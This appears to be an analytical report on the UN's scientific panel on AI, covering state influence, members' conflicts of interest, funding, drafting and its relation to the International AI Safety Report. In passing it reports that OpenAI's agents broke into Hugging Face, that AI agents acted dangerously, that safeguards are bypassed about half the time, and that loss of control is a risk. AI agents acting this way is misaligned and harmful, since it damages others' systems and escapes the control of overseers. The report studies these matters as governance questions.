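The Group of 77 was asking for recommendations that the resolution it had accepted rules out. Its request is still understandable, since a ministry with three officials working on AI needs a list of workable options more than a survey of the literature. The panel could meet much of that need without breaking its rule by setting out what each way of financing computing power has cost and achieved elsewhere, and leaving the choice to the ministry.

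States' suggestions seem to have influenced the plans of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without deciding them. Ressa said that the members had discussed briefs on the environment and child safety, both on the EU's list, and on whether existing AI rules work. But the first brief, released in September, was a study of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened after governments had listed their wishes. The panel was willing to change course for an urgent subject, and it published an unedited version while world leaders were in New York.

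### Geneva and the use of the first report

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. The panel presented its preliminary report there as a common scientific basis for the talks.

Governments have so far used the report mainly as shared background. The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, including that countries need the capacity to use AI well, not just access to it, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.

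The panel's report supports both points, but that is not good evidence of its influence, because developing countries were making similar arguments long before the panel existed. Shared background also did not produce agreement on what to do. The co-chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

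There is little public sign yet that any government has changed a law, a budget or a purchase because of a particular finding. Five months is a short time for that to happen, and the report was preliminary. The first full report, in May 2027, will allow a fairer test.

The closest link between the panel's work and a government's decision is at the Security Council. On 23 September France used its presidency to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The panel had published its brief on Hugging Face two days earlier, and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) lists the brief among the background to the meeting. But France had presumably planned a meeting of ministers well before the brief came out, and it gave a different reason for choosing the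 subject, that AI makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

### Responses from Beijing and Washington

Chinese state media covered the panel favourably. In *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a Chinese-language article for the state news agency, Wang and Chen (2026) called the panel's report an important reference for the Geneva talks. They gave most space to Song Haitao, one of the panel's two Chinese members and the head of an AI institute in Shanghai. Song said that developing countries lacked the capacity to evaluate models, audit their security and set standards. He also said that China was helping systematically through the UN, and that open-source AI suited these countries' local needs.

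The first of these points matches the panel's findings. The praise for China is more awkward, because members serve in a personal capacity and Song was speaking at the panel's most public event of the year. He may have meant it, and the reporters may have chosen the sentence their editors would like best. Xinhua's English version, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), did not mention Song. Neither article mentioned the panel's warning that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

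Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai were also positive, welcoming the report's attention to developing countries and to open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. They added that support from the panel's donors should bring shared ownership, not just the donors' agendas.

American officials have not softened their position. At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His remark was about talks between governments, so it doesn't show whether he disputes any of the panel's findings. The administration is willing to cooperate on AI when it can choose its partner, and it reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents that same month.

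Ressa has argued that the panel's refusal to prescribe policy makes its report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". So far Beijing has used the parts it likes, and there is little sign that the White House has used any of the report.

### How far states can steer the panel

States can influence who sits on the panel, which subjects it hears about and whether it continues, but they cannot edit what it writes. The deletions that governments made in Berlin could not happen under resolution 79/325. A government that dislikes a finding has to argue against it publicly after publication.

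The review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027 gives states their strongest influence over the panel. In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Otherwise, the Assembly has mostly just discussed AI since September. In its general debate, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. The co-chairs must now try to get governments to agree on priorities for governing AI before the review.

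The panel will therefore publish its first full report about four months before states may reconsider its terms. Its members could be tempted to avoid offending anyone that spring. A review after two or three full reports would have been wiser, because states would have had more work to judge and members would have had less reason to worry about any one report.

No single state can close the panel. The United States would need the support of most of the Assembly, and in February only Paraguay sided with it. But diplomats prefer to settle such reviews without a vote, so a determined minority can demand changes in return for its consent. The Group of 77 could also revive its plan for a plenary of governments, especially if its members feel that the panel has neglected them. A plenary seems a more realistic threat to the panel's independence than abolition, because the group has the votes to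 create one and has already proposed it.

### What the panel loses without the United States

The panel still has access to American science despite American opposition. Its members can read whatever American researchers and companies publish, and four of them have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The report is also just as useful to a ministry in Nairobi deciding whether to buy an American model. If the US government will not share its own test results, that ministry needs an outside assessment even more.

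US opposition limits the panel most in studying models that are not yet public. The radiation committee could use American data because the United States had chosen to take part, but the US administration calls the AI panel an overreach and has little reason to share CAISI's test results with it. Companies could still cooperate on their own, but they would have to consider how the White House might react. The White House tried to keep new models even from British testers, and it is unlikely to be more willing to share them with a UN body it voted against.

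American absence could also affect which questions the panel takes up. If American diplomats say little at the twice-yearly briefings, the experts will mostly hear from governments that want more attention to development, capacity and access. These are good subjects, but if the panel gave them most of its time, it would have less to say about frontier models and Washington could ignore it more easily. The choice of the Hugging Face incident for the first brief suggests that the panel's focus has not shifted in this way yet.

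The findings will also be harder to put into effect. The US government can compel the companies that build most frontier models, as it did with Fable 5, while most other governments can only decide whether to buy from them. If the panel found that developers should not be the only judges of an unreleased model, very little might change even if nearly every government agreed. However, California has its own law on frontier developers, and its legislators can consider the panel's findings without the president's approval.

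## Conflicts of interest, funding and the secretariat

States cannot edit what the UN AI Panel writes, but its members' employers, its donors and the UN staff who help with drafting could influence it. Even if nobody gives an order, a scientist may go easy on the company that pays her, the panel may avoid upsetting a donor whose money it will need next year, and an official may word a paragraph to suit his own office.

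### The members' other jobs

Oweke counted four members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The panel's *Panel Members* lists their posts: Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.

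That count leaves out companies in other countries and members who own businesses. Andrei Neznamov, evidently the member Ukraine objected to, is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that develops its own language models. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, and four more members run or helped found smaller technology firms. In total, at least 11 of the 40 members have or once had a business tie to the industry.

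The panel's first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, shows how such ties can matter. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, Google and Salesforce had invested in Hugging Face, and Meta competes with OpenAI. All four employers could gain or lose from how the panel explained the incident. Under a strict rule, their four employees would have taken no part in the brief.

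Which chapters company employees work on may matter more than how many of them sit on the panel. The preliminary report has seven chapters on particular subjects. If the forty members divided evenly among them, each chapter would have about six authors, and one company employee would have more influence over a chapter than four have over the whole panel.

Some relevant ties are to non-profits or fields of research rather than companies. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and has warned about the dangers of advanced systems for years. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear why the preliminary report gave so much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and noted that this focus matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt anyone's integrity, but wanted to know how the panel had ranked its topics.

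The IPCC's policy treats a strongly held view as a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and deals with it by balancing the views on each author team. That seems right for AI too, because anyone who has studied the dangers of AI will have opinions about them.

### What the members' promises cover

Under the UN's safeguards, members serve in a personal capacity, have promised to take no instructions, and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. They also have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", which subjects them to rules on conduct and accountability.

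The promise would help against direct pressure. If Meta told Nickel to get a paragraph removed, he would break the promise by obeying. But employees usually know what their employer would dislike without being told. The promise also doesn't address the conflict of interest of a university researcher who hopes for a job in industry when her term ends in 2029.

Disclosure can deal with these subtler cases only if somebody acts on it. The FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes no committee to review members' disclosures and no rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

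### The donors

The panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for financial and in-kind help, "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". It gives no amounts or conditions and does not distinguish money from in-kind help, as Tucker and colleagues point out.

The amounts matter because they determine how much disruption a donor could threaten to cause by leaving. If the panel costs $4 million a year, the members would hardly notice the loss of a donor that gives $200,000, but losing one that gives $3 million could stop most of the work. Readers of the preliminary report cannot tell whether any of the four donors gives that large a share.

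Each donor country has at least one citizen on the panel. Germany has two, and Japan's member, Yutaka Matsuo, also chairs a committee of experts on AI strategy for his government. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since the 40 members come from 37 countries and most of those paid nothing. The donors' shared wealth is more awkward, because, as Tucker and colleagues observe, a panel that warns about the power of a few rich countries and firms depends on money from three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

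That wealth came from eBay, which Pierre Omidyar founded, but the fund does not simply share the AI industry's interests. Anamitra Deb, a managing director at Omidyar Network, oversaw its work on regulating technology platforms and holding them to account. He also co-wrote *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. An organisation with these aims would probably welcome a finding that AI needs more international oversight, so its money might bias the panel against AI companies. A sceptical American official could object to this as strongly as a critic of Silicon Valley objects to the source of the fund's wealth.

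*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a September investigation for the British outlet Byline Times, alleged that the panel had close ties to other donors, who had financed leading AI companies. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Such an acknowledgement would not be an admission of bias. The UN requires members to disclose conflicts because it expects some to have them. But without public declarations, neither the panel's critics nor its defenders can show how serious a particular tie is, and most people may see only a newspaper's account of it.

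### The staff who help with the drafting

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is also the Secretary-General's envoy on these technologies, and the office has its own policy mandate. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give this office the job. They preferred to draw on the many UN bodies that work on AI, and wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help.

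The panel's FAQ describes a somewhat larger role for the secretariat, which may also give "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". It adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Both statements can be true, but it is largely up to the members to make sure that support does not become direction. The forty members have other jobs, mostly meet online and had about three months to write their first report, so they will welcome competent drafts from the secretariat.

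Three people from United Nations University helped edit and draft that report. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they answered to the panel on content and language, and to the university only on administrative matters. They also had to share their work with the rest of the secretariat. This arrangement is sensible because a drafter is in a much weaker position when a superior in a policy office can change the text.

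However, the secretariat also included nine rapporteurs from five other UN bodies, and the published note on reporting lines covers only the three drafters. Three of the rapporteurs came from UNESCO, which has its own recommendation on the ethics of AI, and two from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Oweke describes UN agencies as competing for mandates and shrinking donor funds. Such an agency would want a scientific panel to find that its programmes work.

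There is little evidence that staff influenced the preliminary report in this way, and it is mixed. The panel spoke favourably of a UN-based platform for talks, which presumably pleased UN officials. But Tucker and colleagues complained that the report made too little use of existing instruments, including UNESCO's recommendation, so if UNESCO's three rapporteurs were trying to promote it, they had little success.

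### The Umeå researchers' proposals

Tucker and his colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden made five proposals in July 2026. They addressed three to the panel itself, which they said should publish its method for reaching conclusions, publish records of deliberations and replies to experts' comments, and show disagreements openly.

The other two recommendations, addressed to member states and the UN Secretariat, concern money and staff. The UN should publish full declarations of interests for every panel member, along with every donor's contribution and conditions. A standing committee should decide when a conflict requires a member to withdraw. Donors should pay into a common or ring-fenced fund, so that nobody can link a particular government's money to a particular piece of work. A "clear firewall" should separate the panel's scientific work from the secretariat.

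The AI Policy Lab (2025), where the researchers work, had already recommended a small secretariat to handle coordination and communication, and a scientific advisory board to oversee the panel and review its work. The board might notice when a paragraph reflected an official's preferences, though someone would have to check the board members' interests as well.

The critics followed their own advice and disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation, a Swedish charity, support their lab. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, added that it had received money from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures took a few lines and let readers judge how much the ties matter.

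The panel's members could do the same without waiting for states to agree on a procedure. There is no clear sign yet that they have. On 30 September 2026, the menu of the website that carries the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* listed publications, members, a timeline, an FAQ and resources, but not declarations of interest or rules of procedure. In October, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) still listed "structural opacity" as one of its four main concerns.

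### How other bodies disclose interests

Other international bodies that rely on experts also collect declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues compare how much of this information three of these bodies publish.

| Body | What happens to experts' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can look up an individual's form in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | The organisation discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
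| IPCC | Individuals disclose in confidence, and a standing committee reviews what they submit |
| UN AI Panel | Members must disclose, but the panel's website had no entry for declarations in late September 2026 |

The IPCC has a decent case for keeping authors' disclosures confidential. It recruits hundreds of unpaid authors for each assessment, and some might refuse if strangers could read about their investments. Its committee can still act on what they disclose. The medicines agency's experts help decide whether a company may sell a particular drug, so an undeclared shareholding could be worth a lot of money to one of them.

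The AI panel is closer to the medicines agency in this respect. It assesses an industry with a handful of leading firms, and its findings can be about one named firm, as in the brief on Hugging Face. It also has only 40 members, so a public register would take little work. Tucker and colleagues recommend the medicines agency's approach, and they seem right. If a few good candidates dropped out because of this approach, the UN would still have plenty of others.

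A register of interests will not do much by itself. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high, and they exaggerated the value. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose how they were paid. The people they advised made some allowance for this, but not enough.

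Scientists with reputations to protect may behave better than students in a coin-guessing experiment. Still, the result is a good reason to have a committee that can keep a member out of a discussion, as Tucker and colleagues propose, instead of leaving readers to correct for the conflicts of interest they find in a database.

### Whether pooled money removes dependence

The most detailed recent plan for pooling money, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), concerns a different group, the private evaluators who test companies' models. Many of these organisations are small, and a developer that pays for a test can hire another evaluator if it dislikes the result. The paper compares their position to that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored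 signs of fraud.

One proposal is an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year when the fund was proposed. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

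This would deal with the Arthur Andersen problem, because no company could hire or dismiss its own examiner. But the evaluators would still depend on the companies as a group. Suppose five developers invest $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion, and each pays the fund 0.05% of its investment. The largest would supply $50 million of the fund's $150 million. If paying is voluntary, that company can stop paying after a bad result, and the fund's managers will know this when they choose the next evaluator.

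A law that made the payments compulsory would help more. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees that drug companies have to pay, so a company cannot withhold its share when it dislikes a decision. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to start the fund, and do not call for compulsory payments. They hope that insurers and liability law will later give companies a reason to keep supporting evaluation.

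Pooling would have a similar effect on the UN panel. If Japan provided a quarter of a common fund, it could not attach its money to a chapter on robotics or withhold it from one on copyright. It could still stop contributing, and the panel would then lose a quarter of its income. Multi-year pledges would protect the members better, especially if the pledges ran past the date when the Secretary-General draws up the next list of names.

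The IPCC is funded mainly by governments' voluntary payments into a common trust fund. It survived the loss of a major donor when the United States stopped contributing in 2017, because other governments paid more. Many governments cared about the IPCC and could share the cost. A panel with four named donors has fewer others to turn to if one stops paying.

The UN could instead pay for the panel entirely from its regular budget, to which every member state must contribute. No donor could then attach conditions. But the United States, which voted against the panel, must contribute 22% of that budget, the largest share, and some members pay late. Long-term commitments from many small voluntary donors may be a safer source of funding.

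### A UN commission with company executives

The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, another new UN-backed group on AI, met in Geneva a week after the UN AI Panel published its preliminary report. The commission has 44 founding members, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Its co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff.

Common Dreams reported that the members include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, but also Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Aidan Gomez of Cohere. Insurgente's *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026) puts the number of members from private companies and investment funds at 27, which would be a clear majority. Insurgente is a Spanish site that describes its work as "counter-information".

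*Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (Davison, 2026) gives the commission's aims as strengthening trust, widening access and using AI to solve practical problems. The commission does not claim to be a scientific assessor. It makes sense to include people who can pay for building data centres or getting AI into clinics. The executives sit on the commission under their companies' names, which makes it clear that Huang, for example, is not a neutral expert on how many chips the world needs.

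But Benioff also listed "ensuring trust and safety" among the subjects of the first meeting. A government should treat the commission's statements about safety as the view of an interested group, as it would a trade association's.

People may also confuse the commission with the panel, since both are new, deal with AI and carry the UN's name. Benioff's chief scientist and one of Smith's employees sit on the panel, and the ITU, which runs the commission, also supplies staff to the panel's secretariat. These links need not affect what the panel writes, but they are a further reason for it to publish its members' interests and explain what the ITU's staff do.

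### Whether to exclude people with industry ties

The usual objection to the simplest remedy, barring anyone with a tie to an AI company, is that it would exclude much of the expertise. Private firms build nearly all the notable models, and Oweke notes that industry also funds much AI research. A professor who has never worked for a developer may still use its computing credits, advise a start-up or have former students on its staff. The ozone treaty's technical committees relied on engineers from industry for similar reasons.

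A broad ban is harder to defend than a narrow one. Excluding people whose main jobs are at the large American companies would have removed four members from the panel, and the UN could surely have found four good replacements. Excluding everyone who has founded or runs a technology firm would have removed at least six more, including Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, who co-founded a company that develops AI for Africans. A ban on anyone with an industry grant might leave too few people who understand frontier models.

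The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine reports "however competent a panel may be". The UN therefore has to weigh what a company's employee adds to a report against the risk that some readers may distrust the report because that person took part.

Two criticisms of the panel's published work bear on conflicts of interest because each concerns a choice that would suit an AI developer. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that the brief on Hugging Face treats a failure of corporate oversight as misbehaviour by a model and gives too little weight to making companies liable for the harm.

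But a researcher who studies how models go wrong would probably frame the incident the same way without any help from industry. The panel also wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices", and criticised developers in its preliminary report for setting their own risk thresholds. Companies that controlled the text would be unlikely to have left such statements in. Even Salvaggio accepts that the panel has real credentials from outside industry. Readers cannot rule out that industry influenced what the members left out, which would be harder to detect.

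Limiting what people with ties to industry or government may do is more promising than banning them completely. Under the plan the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative put to the UN in 2025, a core committee would have no members with such ties. Large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI would sit on a separate advisory council. Each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties, so the panel could still ask them questions and use their knowledge.

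Three people could dominate a small working group, so the Oxford plan should also bar anyone from drafting or approving a finding about their own employer, its close rivals or a company in which they have invested. Under this rule, Barral could explain how developers test a medical model, while members with no job at an AI company would decide whether Google's tests were good enough.

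## How experts turn disputed evidence into an agreed text

Honest experts can read the same studies of AI and disagree, yet governments expect one text. The two international groups resolve such disagreements differently. For the International AI Safety Report, the chair makes the final decision after many people have commented, while the members of the UN AI Panel have to reach agreement among themselves.

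### A chair with the last word

More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but most of them advised or commented. The report describes a writing team of more than 30 people. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), calls all the contributors authors, which could lead a minister to think that they had all agreed on every sentence.

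The work took about a year:

1. **Planning.** Bengio and his advisers planned the edition from February to July 2025.
2. **Drafting.** Two lead writers, three chapter leads and the rest of the team wrote the chapters, using evidence published before December 2025.
3. **Specialist review.** Outside specialists commented on early drafts.
4. **Wider review.** The advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups commented on a combined draft.
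5. **Final text.** The writers and the chair considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the result.

The government nominees gave technical feedback but had no vote, so a government could object to a sentence but not delete it. Outsiders can't see those objections. IPCC authors have to answer every comment in writing, but Bengio and colleagues describe no such requirement for their own team.

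Giving one person the final say lets a team settle arguments and publish between editions. After the first edition in January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* team released two short "key updates", one in October on what models could do and one in November on safeguards. The November update reported that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

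The second edition, published in February 2026, covers fewer risks than the first. Bengio's team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to focus on risks at the frontier of AI, and named the UN AI Panel among the groups that would deal with the dropped topics.

The team has become more precise about disagreement. In the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the experts wrote that some of them thought severe risks were decades away while others expected severe dangers to public safety within a few years, but they did not say how many held each view. The 2026 edition sometimes gives numbers. For example, when forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, the median was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among generalists with a strong record of prediction. The edition also sets out four scenarios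 for 2030, from a standstill to a sharp acceleration, and notes that experts disagree on which is most likely.

Other passages are vaguer. One table lists what "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do, without a count or survey. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards it as a normal technology, so readers might wonder which experts made up the majority.

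### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to the advisory panel. The countries included China, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. Russia and the United States are not on the list, though the United States had nominated an expert for the first edition.

A nomination is a weak form of backing because it commits a government only to sending an expert. The edition also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Still, China's participation makes it harder for the Chinese government to dismiss the report as a Western project. The US government has no such tie to either international group, since it also voted against the UN AI Panel, but American researchers and companies took part in the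 Safety Report.

### Forty members and three months

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had far less time. By its own account, the panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report within three months. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. That is nearly five online meetings a week, so members with other jobs are unlikely to have attended them all.

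The members describe the result as a "broad consensus" and do not expect one another to endorse every point. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". That slip is harmless, but the panel also made mistakes with its evidence:

- According to the summary, laboratories in which AI runs the experiments increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. In the chapters, the tenfold gain is in the amount of data these laboratories produce, which does not mean they discover materials ten times faster.
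- According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60%, compares 2018 with 1940, and applies it only to the United States.
- The panel reports a "1,000% surge" in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser, from between 20 and 30 to 423. By those figures, the increase was at least 1,300%.

None of these three mistakes changes the panel's main conclusions, but two are in the summary, which is all that many ministers will read. Outside reviewers would probably have found them, given a few weeks. In the account of its process, the panel mentions no outside review before publication and leaves wider consultation with experts until afterwards. That was defensible for a document labelled preliminary, but the panel should not do the same with the full report in 2027.

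### Bengio's two roles

Bengio is responsible for the whole text of the Safety Report as its chair, but as co-chair of the UN AI Panel he needs the agreement of other members. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report's 2026 edition.

The UN panel also relies on the Safety Report, citing the 2026 edition at least seven times, including for its warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The edition appears twice in the panel's reference list, under different numbers, so a reader could easily mistake it for two sources. A minister who finds the same conclusion in both reports should not treat it as confirmed by two independent groups.

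Bengio's public statements create another difficulty, because a government that thinks he exaggerates can use them as an excuse to dismiss both reports. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, he told governments that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI agents had recently acted in unacceptably dangerous ways. He may well be right, and a scientist who sees a danger should be free to warn people about it.

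Sharing a chair has benefits. Bengio knows what each group is working on and can keep them from duplicating each other's work, and few people have his standing among researchers. But the two reports would be a better check on each other if someone else chaired the next edition of the Safety Report.

### How long a task AI can finish

Both groups told governments how fast AI agents are improving at long tasks, and both took the finding from METR, a Californian evaluator. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR published the method. They collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from a few seconds to many hours, and timed people doing them. They also gave the tasks to models released since 2019.

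Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers could estimate the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, which they called its time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024 and early 2025.

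Bengio and colleagues describe several limits of this finding. In late 2025 the best models succeeded half the time at tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only at tasks of 25 minutes or less. Many employers would want an even higher success rate. The tasks were also tidier than real work, with complete instructions and no colleagues to coordinate with. In another study, an AI agent wrote code that ran correctly, but people had to do a lot of work on it before a real project could use it. Success at software tasks is also weak evidence of how well AI would do in law or nursing.

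These limits became harder to see as the finding passed from one document to another.

| Document | What it tells readers | Success rate given |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, chapter on future capabilities | Models can finish 30-minute software tasks, and this length doubles about every seven months | 80% |
| Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, press release | Models can finish some software tasks that would take a programmer multiple hours | None |
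| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summary | In one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months | None |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, chart | The doubling time was 6.6 months, then 4.6 months from October 2024 | None |

The phrase "multiple hours" in the press release is fair only if failing half the time is acceptable. The full edition explains this, but a journalist working only from the press release would not have learned it.

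The UN panel was careful to write "certain software tasks" and "one study", but it left out the success rate. Its range also does not quite match its own chart, where the figures round to five and seven months. The "four" in its range may come from METR's earlier estimate.

Whether task length doubles every four months or every seven makes a large difference within a few years. Suppose that a model can finish a 30-minute task today. After 28 months, models could finish tasks of 8 hours (one working day) if the length doubled every seven months, or 64 hours (eight working days) if it doubled every four. The panel added that, if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. How soon depends on the doubling time and on how often the user can tolerate failure.

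The levels in both reports are already out of date, since leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This supports the panel's decision to mention the faster rate, but the panel should still have included the success rate, which would have taken three or four words.

### Whether the panel relies on developers' evidence

The UN panel's references bear out only part of Tucker and colleagues' complaint that it relies on developers' evidence.

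Much of the evidence on capabilities comes from organisations that do not build frontier models. METR measured the task lengths. Epoch AI, a research institute, supplied the scores on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test FrontierMath, although OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's development. The figures on Firefox come from Mozilla, which makes the browser and counted its own security fixes.

The criticism applies better to other claims. The panel's account of how Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in other widely used software relies heavily on Anthropic's own publications. The panel also turned one company's figure into a claim about the industry. It wrote that AI developers were reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code, but its source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

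In the most awkward example, the panel reported that an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" was 93% accurate at the first assessment of patients, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. It did not name the company or whoever ran the test. The source, reference 184, is a trade magazine article about an assistant from Sber Health. The assistant uses the language model developed by Sberbank, which employs panel member Andrei Neznamov. Nothing indicates that he proposed the sentence, but a health ministry choosing a product would want to know where the figure came from, and most officials will not check the reference.

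The UN panel had to use some company evidence, but it could have labelled it. The Safety Report uses an asterisk to mark references that come from AI companies or mostly from their employees. Readers can therefore see that a claim about new AI agents relies on evidence from the agents' developers, while the task-length finding does not. The UN panel could easily do the same in its next report.

### Disagreement that readers cannot see

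The UN panel has to document disagreements as well as consensus, and it documented the disagreement among economists well. The forecasts it set out range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which machines do nearly everything, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel also listed seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

The UN panel's disclaimer implies that its members disagreed on some points, but the panel did not identify any of them. The omission matters most for loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas. In July the panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, but did not say whether existing systems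 could already pose it.

The panel may have left this out because the evidence had changed since February, because its members could not agree, or because nobody thought to include it. A government would respond differently in each case. If the members were split, for instance, it might ask both sides what evidence would change their minds.

Consensus can also make a text bland without anyone intending to hide anything. When forty people have to approve a sentence, they often settle on a version that none of them objects to. For example, almost nobody would dispute the panel's statement that AI has "the potential to revolutionize multiple industries", but no ministry could base a decision on it.

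### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Tucker and colleagues also questioned the attention the panel gave to frontier AI and catastrophic risk. Judged by the amount of text, this complaint is weak, because most of the seven chapters on particular subjects hardly mention catastrophe. The panel reported, for example, that images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexual deepfakes, and described chatbots that encouraged suicidal users. It also warned that software had translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in medical text in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

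The complaint is fairer about how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its work, because the launch covered catastrophe at length but did not mention Tigrinya. The panel chose as its "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa warned more broadly that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits.

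A small chance of an enormous disaster can deserve more attention than a common but limited harm, so the emphasis may be right. However, the panel did not explain how it chose the opportunities and risks it focused on, beyond calling them "some of the most pressing". If it had ranked subjects by the number of people affected, the severity of the harm and the strength of the evidence, critics could have argued with the ranking instead of speculating about the members' research interests.

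### A definition of AI without people

Salvaggio is right that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop it. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from inputs how to generate outputs. The definition doesn't mention anyone who builds, sells or gives instructions to these systems.

Official definitions often don't mention developers. The OECD's widely used version doesn't either, but unlike the panel's, it says that a system works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", which can at least prompt readers to ask whose objectives they are.

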